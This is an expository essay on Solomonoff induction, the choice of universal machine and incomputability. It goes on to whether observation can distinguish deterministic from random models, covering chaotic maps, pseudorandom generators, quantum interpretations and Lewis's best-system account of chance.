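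A predictor that keeps all the hypotheses does not have to choose between deterministic and probabilistic ones. In the earlier example of an alternating string whose exceptions follow an exact 500-bit rule, the exact rule overtakes "alternates, with 5% errors" at about 1,750 observations. Apart from the machine's constant, the mixture's total exceeds the smaller of the two models' totals by at most a few bits. The mixture therefore predicts about as well as the noisy model before that point and about as well as the exact rule afterwards. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, states more generally that on every individual sequence, not only on average, the mixture's total exceeds that of any model in it by at most −log₂ of that model's weight.

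The true process need not be computable either. A coin may land heads with a probability that no program can calculate to arbitrary precision, but computable models can approximate that probability as closely as one likes. Rathmanner and Hutter point out that M predicts well wherever any computable predictor does.

Even overwhelming evidence for a deterministic law leaves some probability that the next observation will break it, and, oddly, that probability can rise as confirming observations accumulate. After n observations of 1, the probability that M gives to a 0 is 2^(−K(n)), up to a constant factor, because the hypothesis "1s up to place n, then a 0" takes about K(n) bits to state. One million is easier to describe than 982,093, so M gives a 0 more probability after a million 1s than after 982,093 of them. Rathmanner and Hutter defend this as reasonable caution, since simple numbers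 often do matter in the world. They add that both probabilities are tiny, and that few people know exactly how many observations they have made.

### When one hypothesis has to be picked

People often want a single theory to explain the data or to build on. The obvious candidate is the shortest program that prints the data, which contributes the largest single term to M(x). *Sequential Predictions based on Algorithmic Complexity* (Hutter, 2005) studies a predictor that uses only this term. The predictor compares the shortest program that continues the data with a 0 to the shortest that continues them with a 1, and treats each extra bit of length as halving the probability.

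In a deterministic, computable world this predictor's probabilities converge to the correct ones, but this may take extremely long. Suppose that on a certain machine a program of 64 zeros prints 0 forever, while 64 ones serve as a prefix for ordinary programs, which makes the machine universal. Every other 64-bit word is a program that prints 0s and then switches to 1s, with a different program switching at each of the first 2⁶⁴ − 2 places. If the data are all 0s, then at each of these places one 64-bit program that fits the data so far predicts another 0 and one predicts a 1. Both programs have the same length, so a predictor that breaks ties the wrong way is wrong 2⁶⁴ − 2 times in a row.

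The mixture M avoids this problem because at each early position only one of the 64-bit programs switches to 1, while nearly 2⁶⁴ others continue with 0. Over that whole stretch, the probabilities M gives to the wrong bit add up to only about 44.

In a probabilistic world, predictions based on the shortest program can stay wrong forever. On another of Hutter's machines, a program consists of a 1 followed by the string to be printed, which must end in 0. The shortest program that prints data x followed by a 0 is 1x0. The shortest one that prints x followed by a 1 is 1x10, which is one bit longer. The predictor therefore assigns 0 twice the probability of 1, even if the data come from a fair coin.

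Suppose the loss is 1 for wrongly predicting 0, 2/3 for wrongly predicting 1, and 0 for a correct prediction. With a fair coin, the best strategy is always to predict 1, which gives an average loss of 1/3. The predictor always predicts 0 and has an average loss of 1/2. M avoids this error because it also includes the longer programs. Those that continue with a 1 are one bit, two bits, three bits and so on longer than the shortest program. Their weights relative to it add up to 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 1, so the two continuations are equally probable. Hutter makes the machine universal by reserving programs that start with a long run of 0s for everything else, and the result still holds with a probability close to 1.

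The predictor also cannot match every error rate exactly, because program lengths are whole numbers. After rescaling, the closest available values above and below an error rate of 5% are 1/17 and 1/33.

These failures are surprising because the largest term and the whole sum are usually close. For nearly all data from a computable process, M(x) is at most a constant times 2 to the power of minus the shortest program's length, however long x grows. But a prediction is the ratio of two such quantities, one for the data with the next bit and one for the data without it, and a constant factor in either is enough to make the prediction inaccurate. Hutter corrects an earlier claim in a standard textbook that this closeness makes the shortest program good for prediction. He does not suggest that the shortest program fails on sequences that occur in practice.

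Picking a single probabilistic model with a two-part code removes the rounding problem, because such a model can state a rate of 5%. Jan Poland and Hutter showed in 2005 that the predictions then converge if the true process is on the list. But their bound on the total error is exponentially worse than the mixture's and grows like 2^(K(μ)) instead of K(μ). For a true process of 100 bits, that is on the order of 10³⁰ instead of 35. The bound is not merely pessimistic, since deterministic models are special cases of probabilistic ones and the example with 64-bit words applies to them too. (Barron and Cover's much better rate, the index of resolvability, required independent observations.)

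### Theories that contain everything

If short programs are good theories, a program that prints all the binary numbers in order, without gaps, looks unbeatable. It is only a few lines long, and its output contains every finite string of bits. In *A Complete Theory of Everything*, Hutter imagines the whole history of the universe recorded in one large file. That file would appear somewhere in the output, so the program generates a perfect description of the world.

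An observer can't use the sequence to predict anything without knowing where their own world is in it, because every possible future also appears there. The string u is the u-th number in the sequence, so stating its position takes about as many bits as stating the string.

Hutter therefore counts the observer's location as part of the theory. Among the theories that reproduce everything an observer has experienced so far, he prefers the one with the smallest sum of

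length of the initial conditions + length of the laws + length of the location.

In a less extreme theory, every computable universe exists. One short program can generate them all by running every program in turn, a few steps at a time. The observer's location then includes the program for their universe. This makes the complete theory only a constant longer than an ordinary theory of that universe, so it is nearly as good but predicts nothing new.

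Specifying the observer's location usually takes very few bits. By Hutter's rough count, it takes about 75 bits to pick out the Sun among all the stars that have ever existed, 3 more for the Earth among the planets and 33 for one person among seven billion, or 111 bits in total. He guesses that a program for the standard model of particle physics and gravity would take about 20,000 bytes, or 160,000 bits, though perhaps a tenth of that would be enough. When astronomers stopped placing humanity at the centre of the universe, they therefore made the location slightly longer but greatly improved the rest of the theory.

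Replacing chance with many worlds takes the same number of bits. A theory that leaves 1,000 fair coin flips to chance needs 1,000 bits to encode the outcomes. The theory becomes deterministic if all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences occur, each in its own universe, but identifying the observer's universe also takes 1,000 bits. Solomonoff's prior includes these bits because only programs that print the observer's own data contribute to M(x), so a program that would otherwise print every sequence must be given the observer's location.

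### Can counting programs prove the razor?

Hutter also offers a proof of Occam's razor that does not assume a preference for simplicity. He assumes that all computable universes exist and that ours is a random one, meaning that every program of up to L bits is equally likely to be the one that generates it. He then lets L grow without limit. To simplify the proof, he also assumes that the observer sees the whole universe from its beginning.

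Suppose the observations so far are 1, 2, 4, 8. Suppose also that the shortest program for doubling has 30 bits, and the shortest for a rival fourth-degree formula, which continues with 7, has 60. If a program does not read past its end, adding bits there does not change its output. Among programs of length L = 100 bits, about 2⁷⁰ are the doubling program plus padding, and about 2⁴⁰ are the rival plus padding. A universe drawn at random from these is therefore about a billion times more likely to continue with 16 than with 7.

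In general, if the shortest program for the observations has l bits, about 2^(L−l) programs reproduce them. Padding alone guarantees roughly that many, and a theorem of algorithmic information theory shows that there are not many more. If the shortest program that also prints a certain continuation has l′ bits, about 2^(L−l′) programs do so. The probability of the continuation is the ratio of the two numbers,

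2^(−(l′ − l)),

so the most probable continuation is the one with the shortest program. As L grows, these probabilities turn into Solomonoff's M. Hutter admits that nearly as many programs may make completely different predictions from the shortest one. He says that they seldom matter in practice but can do so in theory, as the examples in the previous section on picking one hypothesis would lead one to expect, and that averaging over all the programs avoids the problem.

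Hutter emphasizes that weighting all programs equally, if anything, strongly favors long ones, since most programs of up to L bits have nearly L bits. Choosing the length at random first gives the same result, as long as the probabilities of long lengths don't fall too fast. Still, the proof assumes that programs are the right things to treat equally. If all strings of observations were equally likely instead, the "no free lunch" result would apply and no method would do better than guessing. Hutter replies that this would mean predicting pure noise. In his view, assuming that the world has some computable structure is as safe as assuming that logic applies to it.

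The possibilities can be divided in several ways, and the division affects their probabilities. Sunehag and Hutter describe a closed box that contains an apple, an orange or a carrot. Treating the three equally gives the carrot a probability of 1/3, but treating fruit and vegetable as equally likely gives the carrot 1/2. Programs for a universal machine are one way of dividing the possibilities. *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications* (2022) considers machines that are not universal, on which some simple outputs are improbable. With a finite-state transducer, a machine with a small fixed memory, uniform sampling gave a prediction accuracy of only 63%. The paper concludes that the argument for simpler hypotheses still holds for such machines but is somewhat weaker.

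Sterkenburg has a more basic objection. In 2016 he argued that what passes for a bias towards simplicity in Solomonoff's theory is really an assumption of effectiveness, meaning that the data come from a process that a program can calculate or at least approximate. His 2026 chapter bases a similar conclusion on an extension of Wood and colleagues' theorem. Instead of fair coin flips, one may feed the universal machines with random bits from almost any other computable source, and the same family of priors results. (The source must not give any single infinite sequence a positive probability, and the machines have to suit it.)

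If each input bit is a 1 with probability 90%, a program of twenty 1s has probability 0.12 and a program of five 0s has probability 0.00001, so a longer program can be far more probable than a shorter one. Yet these biased bits and fair coin flips produce the same set of priors, so whether such a prior favours short programs depends on how one chooses to represent it.

The guarantee of good predictions requires only that the prior dominate every model on the list, however the prior is written. This means that for each model ν there is a constant c > 0 such that the prior gives every string x a probability of at least c · ν(x). Wood and colleagues showed that some priors with this property do not belong to Solomonoff's family, and asked whether belonging to it has any advantage for prediction. Sterkenburg thinks it is unclear what Occam's razor adds to dominance.

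The constant c does affect how soon the predictions become good. The term K(μ) in the bound on the total error is −log₂ of the true model's weight, and the bound also holds for other choices of weights if K(μ) is replaced accordingly. A predictor that gives short programs more weight will learn faster if the true process has a short program in the chosen language, but more slowly than a rival whose weights happen to favour the true process more. Since the weights add up to no more than 1, every predictor must give very little weight to most models in an infinite list. The theory justifies giving the long models little weight only by assuming that programs are drawn by flipping coins.

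### The choice of machine

The preference for doubling depends on the choice of machine. On a machine where the one-bit program 0 prints the values of the fourth-degree formula and every ordinary program must be preceded by a 1, the formula takes one bit instead of 60, and doubling takes 31 instead of 30. The odds for the number after 1, 2, 4, 8 therefore change from about a billion to one for 16 to about a billion to one for 7.

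If the next number is 16, the formula is ruled out. The remaining programs have all lost the same factor of 2 in weight, so the predictions are the same as the old machine's. In general, changing the machine lengthens the shortest program for a process by at most the length of a translating program. A 100-bit translator would raise the bound for the 100-bit process from 35 to 69.

Rathmanner and Hutter accept that for any continuation of a short sequence, one can find a machine that predicts it. They say the choice of machine stops mattering as the sequence grows, and they recommend lengthening the sequence by putting previous knowledge before the new data. In the extreme case, the predictor would first receive everything scientists have recorded and then the sequence 1, 2, 4, 8.

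Sterkenburg is less reassured. For two fixed machines, a sequence's complexities per observation approach each other as the sequence grows. But for a fixed sequence, the complexities on two machines chosen afterwards can differ by any amount. He also notes that for any two of Solomonoff's predictors, there are infinite sequences on which their predictions never converge. This qualifies Rathmanner and Hutter's statement but does not refute it for ordinary data, because if a computable process generates the sequence, both predictors converge with probability 1 to the true probabilities, and hence to each other.

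### No program can make these predictions

No program can calculate M's predictions. Gilboa and Samuelson show how to simulate any computable predictor and do the opposite of what it predicts, which produces a computable sequence that the predictor never learns. The philosopher Hilary Putnam used an argument of this kind in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to construct a formal logic of induction.

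The strange models on the list were meant to get around this. M(x) can be approximated from below by running all programs in parallel and adding 2^(−ℓ(p)) whenever a program p has printed x. But the predicted probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x followed by 1) divided by M(x). The estimates of both numbers rise as the programs run, so their ratio may rise and fall, and nobody can tell how close it is to its final value.

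Sterkenburg gives a short proof that the predictions can't be approached from below either. If they could, a program could build a sequence by writing 1s until it calculates that the probability of another 1 is above 1/2, then writing a 0 and starting again. The program would always reach another 0, because the predictor would eventually learn a sequence that continued with 1s forever. The sequence is therefore computable, but the predictor favours a 1 wherever the sequence has a 0, which contradicts its guarantee for computable sequences.

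Anyone using the method must stop the calculation at some point. If the stopping rule is a program, the whole procedure is a program and loses the guarantee, and if it isn't, nobody can carry it out. Sterkenburg concludes that there is no universal method of prediction. He adds that if the predictor need not be computable, a plain mixture of all the computable models would do just as well, without the noncomputable ones.

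Rathmanner and Hutter regard M as a "gold standard", in Solomonoff's phrase. They compare it to perfect play in chess, which no computer can work out in full but programs approximate very well. Their best example of an approximation is context tree weighting, a data compression method. In its models, the probability of the next bit can depend on a limited number of preceding bits, and that number can vary with the pattern of those bits. The number of such models grows doubly exponentially with the maximum number of preceding bits, yet the method efficiently calculates the exact average over all of them, with more weight on the simpler ones. It can learn that a string alternates with 5% errors without anyone having to pick a single model. But it can't discover the program for π, which isn't among its models.

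## Can evidence show whether the world is deterministic?

Solomonoff's prior can be built from deterministic programs or from probabilistic models, so someone can predict with it without deciding whether the world is deterministic. Physicists and philosophers would still like to know, but this is hard to find out by observation, as a one-line rule shows.

Take a number x between 0 and 1, double it, and drop the whole-number part of the result:

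x → 2x mod 1.

Mathematicians call this rule the doubling map. Starting from 0.3, it produces 0.6, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and so on. Suppose an observer can't see x and receives only a report of 0 when x is below 1/2 and 1 otherwise. Starting from 0.3, the reports begin 0, 1, 0, 0, 1.

In binary, doubling a number moves its digits one place to the left, and dropping the whole-number part deletes the digit that has crossed the point. The reports are therefore the binary digits of the starting number, in order. If the starting number is uniformly random, the reports have the same probabilities as fair coin flips. For example, the reports begin 0, 1 when the starting number is from 1/4 up to 1/2. Half of these numbers, the ones below 3/8, give 0 as the third report, and the other half give 1. Every possible record leaves the same even split, so knowing the rule and all the past reports doesn't help predict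 the next one.

Nor does the rule save any bits. With the fair-coin model, 1,000 reports take 1,000 bits. With the doubling map, the reports follow from the starting number, but one has to state its first 1,000 binary digits, which also takes 1,000 bits. (A computer that stores only 53 binary digits of x runs out after 53 steps and then reports 0 forever.)

The doubling map can also produce any record, so the hypothesis that the reports come from a doubling map with an unknown starting number rules out none of them. Starting from 1/3, which is 0.010101... in binary, the map produces a perfectly alternating record. Another starting number gives the alternating string with its 50 exceptions, and the shortest known description of that number's first 1,000 binary digits is again about 291 bits long.

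Suppes (1993), in *The Transcendental Character of Determinism*, complains that philosophers often fail to distinguish determinism from predictability. Caprara and Vulpiani (2016), in *Chaos and Stochastic Models in Physics*, call the two completely unrelated, since determinism concerns how nature behaves and predictability concerns what people can compute. That goes a little too far for the doubling map, because an observer who knew the first 20 digits of x could predict 20 reports, though they would have to guess after that.

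### When two models give the same predictions

How common are such cases? The mathematicians Ornstein and Weiss (1991) studied them in *Statistical properties of chaotic systems*, and Suppes drew philosophical conclusions from this kind of result. Werndl (2009) gives the most careful philosophical treatment in *Are Deterministic Descriptions And Indeterministic Descriptions Observationally Equivalent?*, and her argument has three parts.

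The argument assumes that measurements have finite accuracy. An instrument can display only finitely many readings, while the system usually has infinitely many states, so many states must share a reading. For instance, all numbers below 1/2 might give the reading 0. The argument fails without this assumption, because someone who could measure the exact state would see that the same state always has the same successor.

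The next premise limits the class of systems to those with a deterministic rule and a probability for every region of their states, where applying the rule leaves these probabilities unchanged. Newtonian systems that conserve energy qualify. Werndl assumes that the numbers really are probabilities, for example because they equal the share of time that the system spends in each region in the long run. She also requires that the rule never carries a region with a probability between 0 and 1 exactly onto itself, after any number of steps. A clock hand that jumps between 12 positions is perfectly predictable, and it doesn't meet this condition because every position recurs after 12 steps.

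A deterministic system and a random process are observationally equivalent if they have the same possible readings and give every sequence of readings the same probability. Werndl proves that under these conditions, measuring the deterministic system with any instrument that has at least two possible readings produces a nontrivial random process. Nontrivial here means that at least one reading can be followed by two or more different readings, each with a probability below 1.

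Most systems of this kind meet the condition, in the mathematicians' sense of "most", but the ones scientists use are a small and unusual selection. Many Newtonian systems divide into regions that never mix, so the theorem doesn't apply to them as a whole. Mathematicians have conjectured but not yet proved that it applies within the unstable regions.

Every random process has a deterministic equivalent. Its state is the entire history of outcomes, past and future, and its rule moves one place along that history at each step, while the observer sees only the current place. Werndl calls this a cheat from a philosophical perspective, because the states already contain the outcomes. *Physics without Determinism* (2019) mentions a similar trick, which makes any theory deterministic by adding the results of all possible experiments to it. In terms of description length, such a model is an exact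 list of the outcomes, and it needs at least as many bits as the random process it replaces.

Some deterministic systems that scientists actually use behave like a series of coin flips or dice rolls when observed with a suitable instrument. Examples include a ball bouncing between convex obstacles and some collections of colliding hard spheres. Until the 1960s, mathematicians mostly believed that no deterministic system used in science could be equivalent to such a series. Kolmogorov tried to separate deterministic from probabilistic models by how much new information they produce per step, but this failed because many Newtonian systems also keep producing new information.

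More precise instruments would not expose the determinism of the doubling map. Suppose the observer can read three binary digits of x instead of one. After the reading 010, the next is either 100 or 101, each with probability 1/2. The readings form a Markov chain with eight states. A ten-digit instrument has 1,024 possible readings, but each still has two equally probable successors. The observer can now predict the next nine one-digit readings, but not the one after that, because it depends on the eleventh digit of x, which the instrument does not show.

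Werndl proves that this continues at every level of accuracy for a large class of systems. Her example is the baker's system, a two-dimensional relative of the doubling map that stretches a square, cuts it in half and stacks the halves. A Markov chain with 65,536 readings is enough to stay within 0.01 of the true position at all times. Independent coin flips or dice rolls can't achieve this, because at high accuracy the next position depends on the current one. Ornstein and Weiss's general definition allows the two models to differ on a small fraction of occasions. In a later chapter, *Determinism and Indeterminism*, Werndl accepts the objection that these occasions might come at regular intervals, which an observer could notice. She adds that for several systems there are Markov chains with no such exceptions.

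Two models can give the same predictions without being equally useful as descriptions. Werndl's theorem also covers a point that moves around a circle by the same irrational fraction of a turn at each step, which is not chaotic. Suppose the fraction is (3 − √5)/2, or about 38.2%, and the observer learns only which half of the circle the point is in. Across all starting points, there are at most 2,000 possible records of 1,000 reports, so about 11 bits are enough to identify the right one. A Markov chain based only on the last report needs about 790 bits. A random process can match the rotation exactly, but the obvious way to write it down is to state the rotation and choose the starting point at random, which puts all the randomness in those 11 bits and leaves the rest of the model a deterministic law.

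### Indirect evidence

Suppes thought that observation could not settle the choice between deterministic and random models of chaotic systems. *The Noninvariance of Deterministic Causal Models*, his 1999 paper, called the determinism of the world "a transcendental metaphysical idea" that no broad framework of data can verify. The philosopher John Winnie had objected in 1998 that the deterministic model is better, because a random model that works today may fail when instruments improve, while the deterministic one will not need replacing.

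In *On Choosing Between Deterministic and Indeterministic Models*, Werndl (2011) agrees with Winnie only about observations that are possible in principle, and only if their accuracy has no limit. The random model has a fixed number of states, so it is wrong if ever finer measurements keep revealing new ones, while the deterministic model is wrong if they show that there are no more. But scientists have to choose with the instruments they have, which may not distinguish the two models.

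Werndl's own solution relies on indirect evidence. Galileo's theory of falling bodies on Earth makes no predictions about planets, but observations of planets support it because they support Newton's mechanics, from which Galileo's theory approximately follows. A rival theory that made the same predictions as Galileo's but followed from no wider theory would lack this support. Werndl argues that a deterministic model derived from Newtonian mechanics likewise gains support from the success of other Newtonian models, and that a random model with the same predictions does not.

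This argument can be put in terms of bits. A description of many bodies has to state Newton's laws only once, whereas a separate law for each body would take more bits every time. But once the laws are stated, a random model also takes only a few more bits. It can be described as "Newtonian mechanics, as seen through an instrument with ten binary digits", and it makes the same predictions. One could object that this model shares all the indirect evidence, since it follows from the same laws. Werndl can answer that anyone who derives it this way has already accepted the deterministic laws. If the random model is taken to mean that there is nothing beneath the tenth digit, it no longer follows from them. The disagreement is then over whether success at the measurable digits supports claims about the rest.

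It is also disputed whether Newtonian mechanics is deterministic. The philosopher John Norton described a point mass at rest on top of a dome of a particular shape. The mass can stay there forever without violating Newton's second law. It can also stay until any time T and then slide off, at a distance from the top of

r(t) = (t − T)⁴ / 144

in suitable units. Nothing in the equations selects T or even gives it a probability. Some critics reply that a real dome would bend slightly, which would remove the problem, and others that Newton's laws implicitly exclude forces that change so abruptly near a point. Werndl thinks the answer depends on what one takes Newtonian mechanics to include. The dome does little damage to her argument about ordinary systems such as billiards, whose equations have a single solution for almost every starting state. A more serious problem is that Newtonian mechanics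 is only an approximation to quantum mechanics. Werndl had already acknowledged in 2009 that the random description may be preferable if a fundamental theory suggests it.

### A million bits from a 128-bit seed

Apart from the rotating point, the deterministic models so far have saved few or no bits compared with coin flips. But computers routinely produce data for which a deterministic model would save an enormous number of bits, yet is practically impossible to find. A pseudorandom generator is a deterministic program that turns a short string, the seed, into a much longer one that looks random. For example, it may encrypt the numbers 1, 2, 3, ... with the seed as the secret key. Simulations and card games depend on such programs.

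Suppose the generator takes 5,000 bits to write down and produces a million bits from a 128-bit seed. The shortest description of its output is at most about 5,128 bits long, compared with a million under the fair-coin model. The deterministic model therefore gives a much shorter two-part code, but somebody who has only the output may never discover it. Even if they know the generator, they have 2¹²⁸ possible seeds to try. A machine testing a billion billion seeds per second would need about eleven trillion years to try them all.

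Cryptographers call a generator secure if no efficient test can tell its output from coin flips with more than a negligible advantage. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the seed's length. Equivalently, no efficient method can predict the next bit noticeably better than guessing. Nobody has proved that secure generators exist, but they do if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Modern cryptography relies on the assumption that one-way functions exist.

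### Simplicity under a time limit

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, change the two-part code to take such limits into account. They admit only programs P that can do two things within a fixed number of steps. P must be able to produce random samples from its distribution, and it must be able to calculate the probability of any given string. Among these programs, they choose the one with the smallest value of

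|P| + E[ −log₂ P(X) ],

where |P| is the program's length and E is the average over all the data X that the source might produce. The length of the chosen program is the "epiplexity" of the source, meaning the structure that an observer with this much computing time can extract. The remaining term is the time-bounded entropy, the part that is random for this observer.

The source in the example is the generator with a randomly chosen seed. Three models are worth comparing:

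| Model | Bits for the model | Bits for the data | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | a few | 1,000,000 | none |
| Generator with an unknown seed | 5,000 | 128 | calculating a string's probability is infeasible |
| Generator with one particular seed | 5,128 | 0 | wrong for every other seed |

The time limit excludes the generator with an unknown seed, which would otherwise look best, and leaves the fair coin as the simplest model. The generator is easy to sample from, since one only has to choose a seed and run the program. But calculating the probability of a given string requires finding out whether any seed produces it, which is infeasible for a secure generator.

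Finzi and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a secure generator produces n bits, the time-bounded entropy is more than n − 2 − nε and at most n + c, and the epiplexity is at most c + nε. Here c is a constant and ε is the negligible advantage that an efficient test can have. An observer with limited time therefore sees almost pure noise and almost no structure. (The theorem concerns how the required time grows with the seed's length, so a generator with exactly 128 bits only illustrates it.)

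The average over seeds matters because, for any one output string, the program that contains the right seed is short and runs quickly, so a limit on the model's running time does not exclude it. The observer has no feasible way to find that program, but for someone who has been given the seed, the million bits contain no noise.

A time limit can also make the best available model longer than the true law. Finzi and colleagues give the example of Conway's Game of Life, in which a few short rules determine how patterns of cells on a grid change. An observer with unlimited time can apply the rules, but one with too little time to simulate every step has to learn what kinds of objects appear, how they move and what happens when they collide, which takes more bits than the rules do. The limit also rules out the method that made the structure function flat, because calculating which strings all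 short programs print would take far too long.

### Chance in quantum mechanics

Quantum mechanics gives probabilities for the results of measurements, and physicists disagree about what explains them. For example, a magnet can deflect an electron up or down, depending on a property called spin, and in a suitable experiment each result has probability 1/2. According to collapse theories, the electron's wave function, which determines these probabilities, physically changes at random in an event called a collapse. In the version that Ghirardi, Rimini and Weber published in 1986, each particle collapses about once in several hundred million years. A measuring device contains so many particles that some of them collapse almost immediately, and this settles the result. The chance is irreducible because nothing in the theory determines when or where a collapse occurs.

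David Bohm's 1952 theory gives the usual quantum probabilities with deterministic laws. Particles always have exact positions, and the wave function guides their motion. In the experiment with the magnet, an electron goes up if it starts in the upper half of its wave and down if it starts in the lower half. The experimenter can't know the exact starting position, which is random in the same way as the starting number of the doubling map.

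Specifying a million such results takes a million bits in a collapse theory. In Bohm's theory the results follow from the starting positions, but stating those positions precisely enough also takes a million bits. The laws differ, since Bohm's theory adds an equation for the positions and collapse theories add a rule for the collapses. The difference in the laws' lengths is the same however many results there are, and it may depend on the language used to write them.

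Winnie's argument from better instruments doesn't help here, because Bohm's theory implies that nobody can measure the positions precisely enough to predict the results. Indirect evidence doesn't help much either. Both theories use the same equation for the wave function between collapses, so most of the evidence for quantum mechanics supports both. The one observable difference is that the collapses in Ghirardi, Rimini and Weber's theory would heat matter very slightly, which experiments could detect if the effect is strong enough. But detecting this heating would only show that collapses happen, and their times could still follow a hidden rule.

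John Bell proved in 1964 that certain deterministic theories can't reproduce all the predictions of quantum mechanics, and experiments have since confirmed those predictions. But his theorem excludes only theories in which influences are local and the hidden state is independent of what the experimenters choose to measure. Bohm's theory is not local, so the theorem doesn't exclude it. *Does Chance Hide Necessity?* (2014) concludes that after Bell, choosing between determinism and indeterminism is at best a philosophical matter, and then argues for determinism on the grounds of parsimony. Some probabilities come from deterministic processes, as in fluids and pseudorandom generators, and the paper argues that if all of them did, the world would have only one kind of event. But determinism doesn't reduce the description length, because the starting positions take as many bits as the random results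 they replace.

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber conjectures in *The New AI* that any apparent randomness in physics must come from an undiscovered fast pseudorandom generator, and he says people should look for it. He does not consider Bell's theorem evidence against this. A single program that computed the whole history of the universe, including the experimenters' choices, would indeed not have to meet the theorem's conditions. Hutter also considers this possibility. If the generator were as short as the one in the example, describing a million results would take only about 5,128 bits.

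The possibility of a shorter description is not evidence that the conjecture is true. With weights based on description length, a 5,000-bit generator with an unknown seed starts with far less weight than a fair coin. If some seed produces exactly the observed record of a million results, the generator's likelihood is about 2⁻¹²⁸ compared with the coin's 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, so the generator is almost certainly right. If no seed does, the generator's likelihood is 0. Nobody can feasibly find out whether such a seed exists, and the short description exists only if it does.

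Schmidhuber reaches his stronger conclusion by assuming that the universe's history was drawn from his "speed prior", which favours histories that a program can compute quickly. He also infers that large-scale quantum computers will not work well, since simulating them would take exponentially growing resources. A large quantum computer that worked as intended would therefore count against the speed prior, although a slower generator could still produce the randomness. In *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything*, he uses a prior without the speed requirement and argues that, because the universe has been regular so far, its program is probably short and its future less than maximally random. But this regularity is in the laws and the probabilities. Individual quantum measurements have shown none, and a short program for the laws could still leave their results to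 chance.

Evidence could settle the question in favor of determinism. Suppose somebody found a 5,128-bit program that printed a record of a million quantum results. Fewer than one in 2⁹⁹⁴⁰⁰⁰ of all possible records of that length have a program that short, so luck would not be a credible explanation. Failing to find a program proves much less. As Finzi and colleagues point out, a theorem of Chaitin's implies that every formal system of mathematics has a limit, often no more than a few thousand bits, and contains no proof that any particular string requires a program longer than that.

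Even finding the program would not rule out chance entirely. A model that follows the program but has a one-in-a-trillion chance of error on each result would fit the million results almost perfectly. The exact program is simpler than this model, but only by the few bits needed to state the error rate.

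## Chance as part of the best summary of the world

So far, the trade-off between brevity and accuracy has been a problem for people who have seen only part of the data. The philosopher David Lewis used the same trade-off to explain what laws and chances are. In *Humean Supervenience Debugged* (1994), he imagined having all the facts, past and future, and asked how best to summarize them. On his account, the laws of nature are what the best summary implies, and events have chances if that summary mentions chances.

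### Lewis's best system

Lewis compares deductive systems, each consisting of a set of axioms and everything that follows from them. *Infinitesimal chances and the laws of nature* (Elga, 2003) lists the three virtues used to compare them: simplicity, strength and fit. A system is simple if it is concise, and strong if it is informative about what happens and what the chances are. Its fit is its likelihood, the probability it gives to the actual course of history. A system that doesn't mention chances has perfect fit by definition.

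Suppose a world consists only of 1,000 coin tosses, and 100 of them, scattered haphazardly, land heads. A list of all the results is as strong as a system can be, but it takes about 470 bits. "Each toss independently has a 1/10 chance of heads" takes one line and gives the actual history a probability of 2⁻⁴⁶⁹. "Each toss independently has a 1/2 chance of heads" is just as short, but gives that history a probability of only 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The system with 1/10 is plausibly the best of the three. If so, every toss in this world has a 1/10 chance of heads, including those that landed heads.

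In a gram of radium, about 37 billion atoms decay every second, at moments that show no pattern. A system could list all these moments, or it could give the half-life, which is 1,600 years. Lewis doesn't allow a system to do both. It may include a particular atom's decay at noon only if it also gives the atom no chance of doing otherwise.

The account is called "Humean", after David Hume, because it holds that laws and chances add nothing to what actually happens. On this view, a fair coin could not have produced those 1,000 tosses by bad luck, since in that world the coin isn't fair. Loewer (2004), in *David Lewis's Humean Theory of Objective Chance*, admits that many people instead find it intuitive that different laws and chances could lead to the same history. Their usual alternative is to treat chance as a propensity, a tendency in the coin that helps bring about the result. Loewer objects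 that it is a mystery how a propensity could steer events, and why people should adjust their expectations to it.

People should match their expectations to chances, a rule Lewis called the Principal Principle. Someone who knows that an event has chance x, and has no further information about whether it happens, should expect it to degree x. Loewer argues that the best-system account explains why. A statement of chance is informative only to people who let it set their degrees of belief, so the principle is already part of how the best system is selected. For the coin, someone who always believed things to degree 1 minus the stated probability would pick the system that gives heads a probability of 9/10, and so would expect heads to degree 1/10, like everybody else.

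The Principal Principle also led to what Lewis called the "big bad bug" in his own account of chance. Suppose about half of 1,000 tosses land heads, including exactly half of the first 500. The best system sets the chance of heads at 1/2, so after toss 500 it gives a run of 500 further heads a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰⁰. But if that run had occurred, 750 tosses would have landed heads and a different system would have been best. Someone certain that the system with 1/2 is best must therefore give this run probability 0, while the Principal Principle requires them to give it 2⁻⁵⁰⁰. In 1994 Lewis changed the principle so that people match their degree of belief in an event to its chance given that the system is true. The revised principle also gives the run probability 0, and it makes almost no difference in ordinary cases. Finn (2014), in *Humean Supervenience Rebugged*, argues that the repair fails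 because Lewis misdiagnosed the problem.

### Weighing the virtues

Lewis never said how to weigh simplicity against strength or fit. He hoped that one system would come out far ahead under any reasonable weighting, which he described as nature being "kind". If two systems tied, only what they shared would count as law, and if no system were any good, there would be no laws.

Loewer treats fit as a kind of information, which suggests measuring everything in bits and counting them equally, as the two-part code does. But chance then has no advantage. For the alternating string, listing the 50 exceptions took practically the same number of bits as treating them as random errors. If the string were the whole world, counting bits wouldn't settle whether the exceptions happened by chance. A larger world wouldn't help, because both totals would grow together. Such a world has chances only if a bit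 saved in the laws counts for more than a bit of fit.

A defender of Lewis can reply that no reasonable person would call a list of all radium decays simple, however many bits it saves elsewhere. That seems right, but then which system is best depends partly on the standards of simplicity, not only on nature's kindness. Meyer (2025), in *Best Systems in Lawless Worlds*, objects that the account attributes laws even to worlds that have none. In a world of patternless fair coin tosses, for example, the best system is "independent tosses, each with a 1/2 chance of heads", which one could read either as a law or as a statement that there is no law.

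A system's simplicity also depends on its vocabulary. Suppose a predicate F applies to everything in a world exactly like ours and to nothing in any other. "Everything is F" would then be a very short system that excludes every history but the actual one. This is like designing a code after seeing the data, or choosing a universal machine on which a particular program is short. Lewis ruled this out by requiring every system to use only predicates for "perfectly natural" properties, such as mass and charge, which he expected physics to discover.

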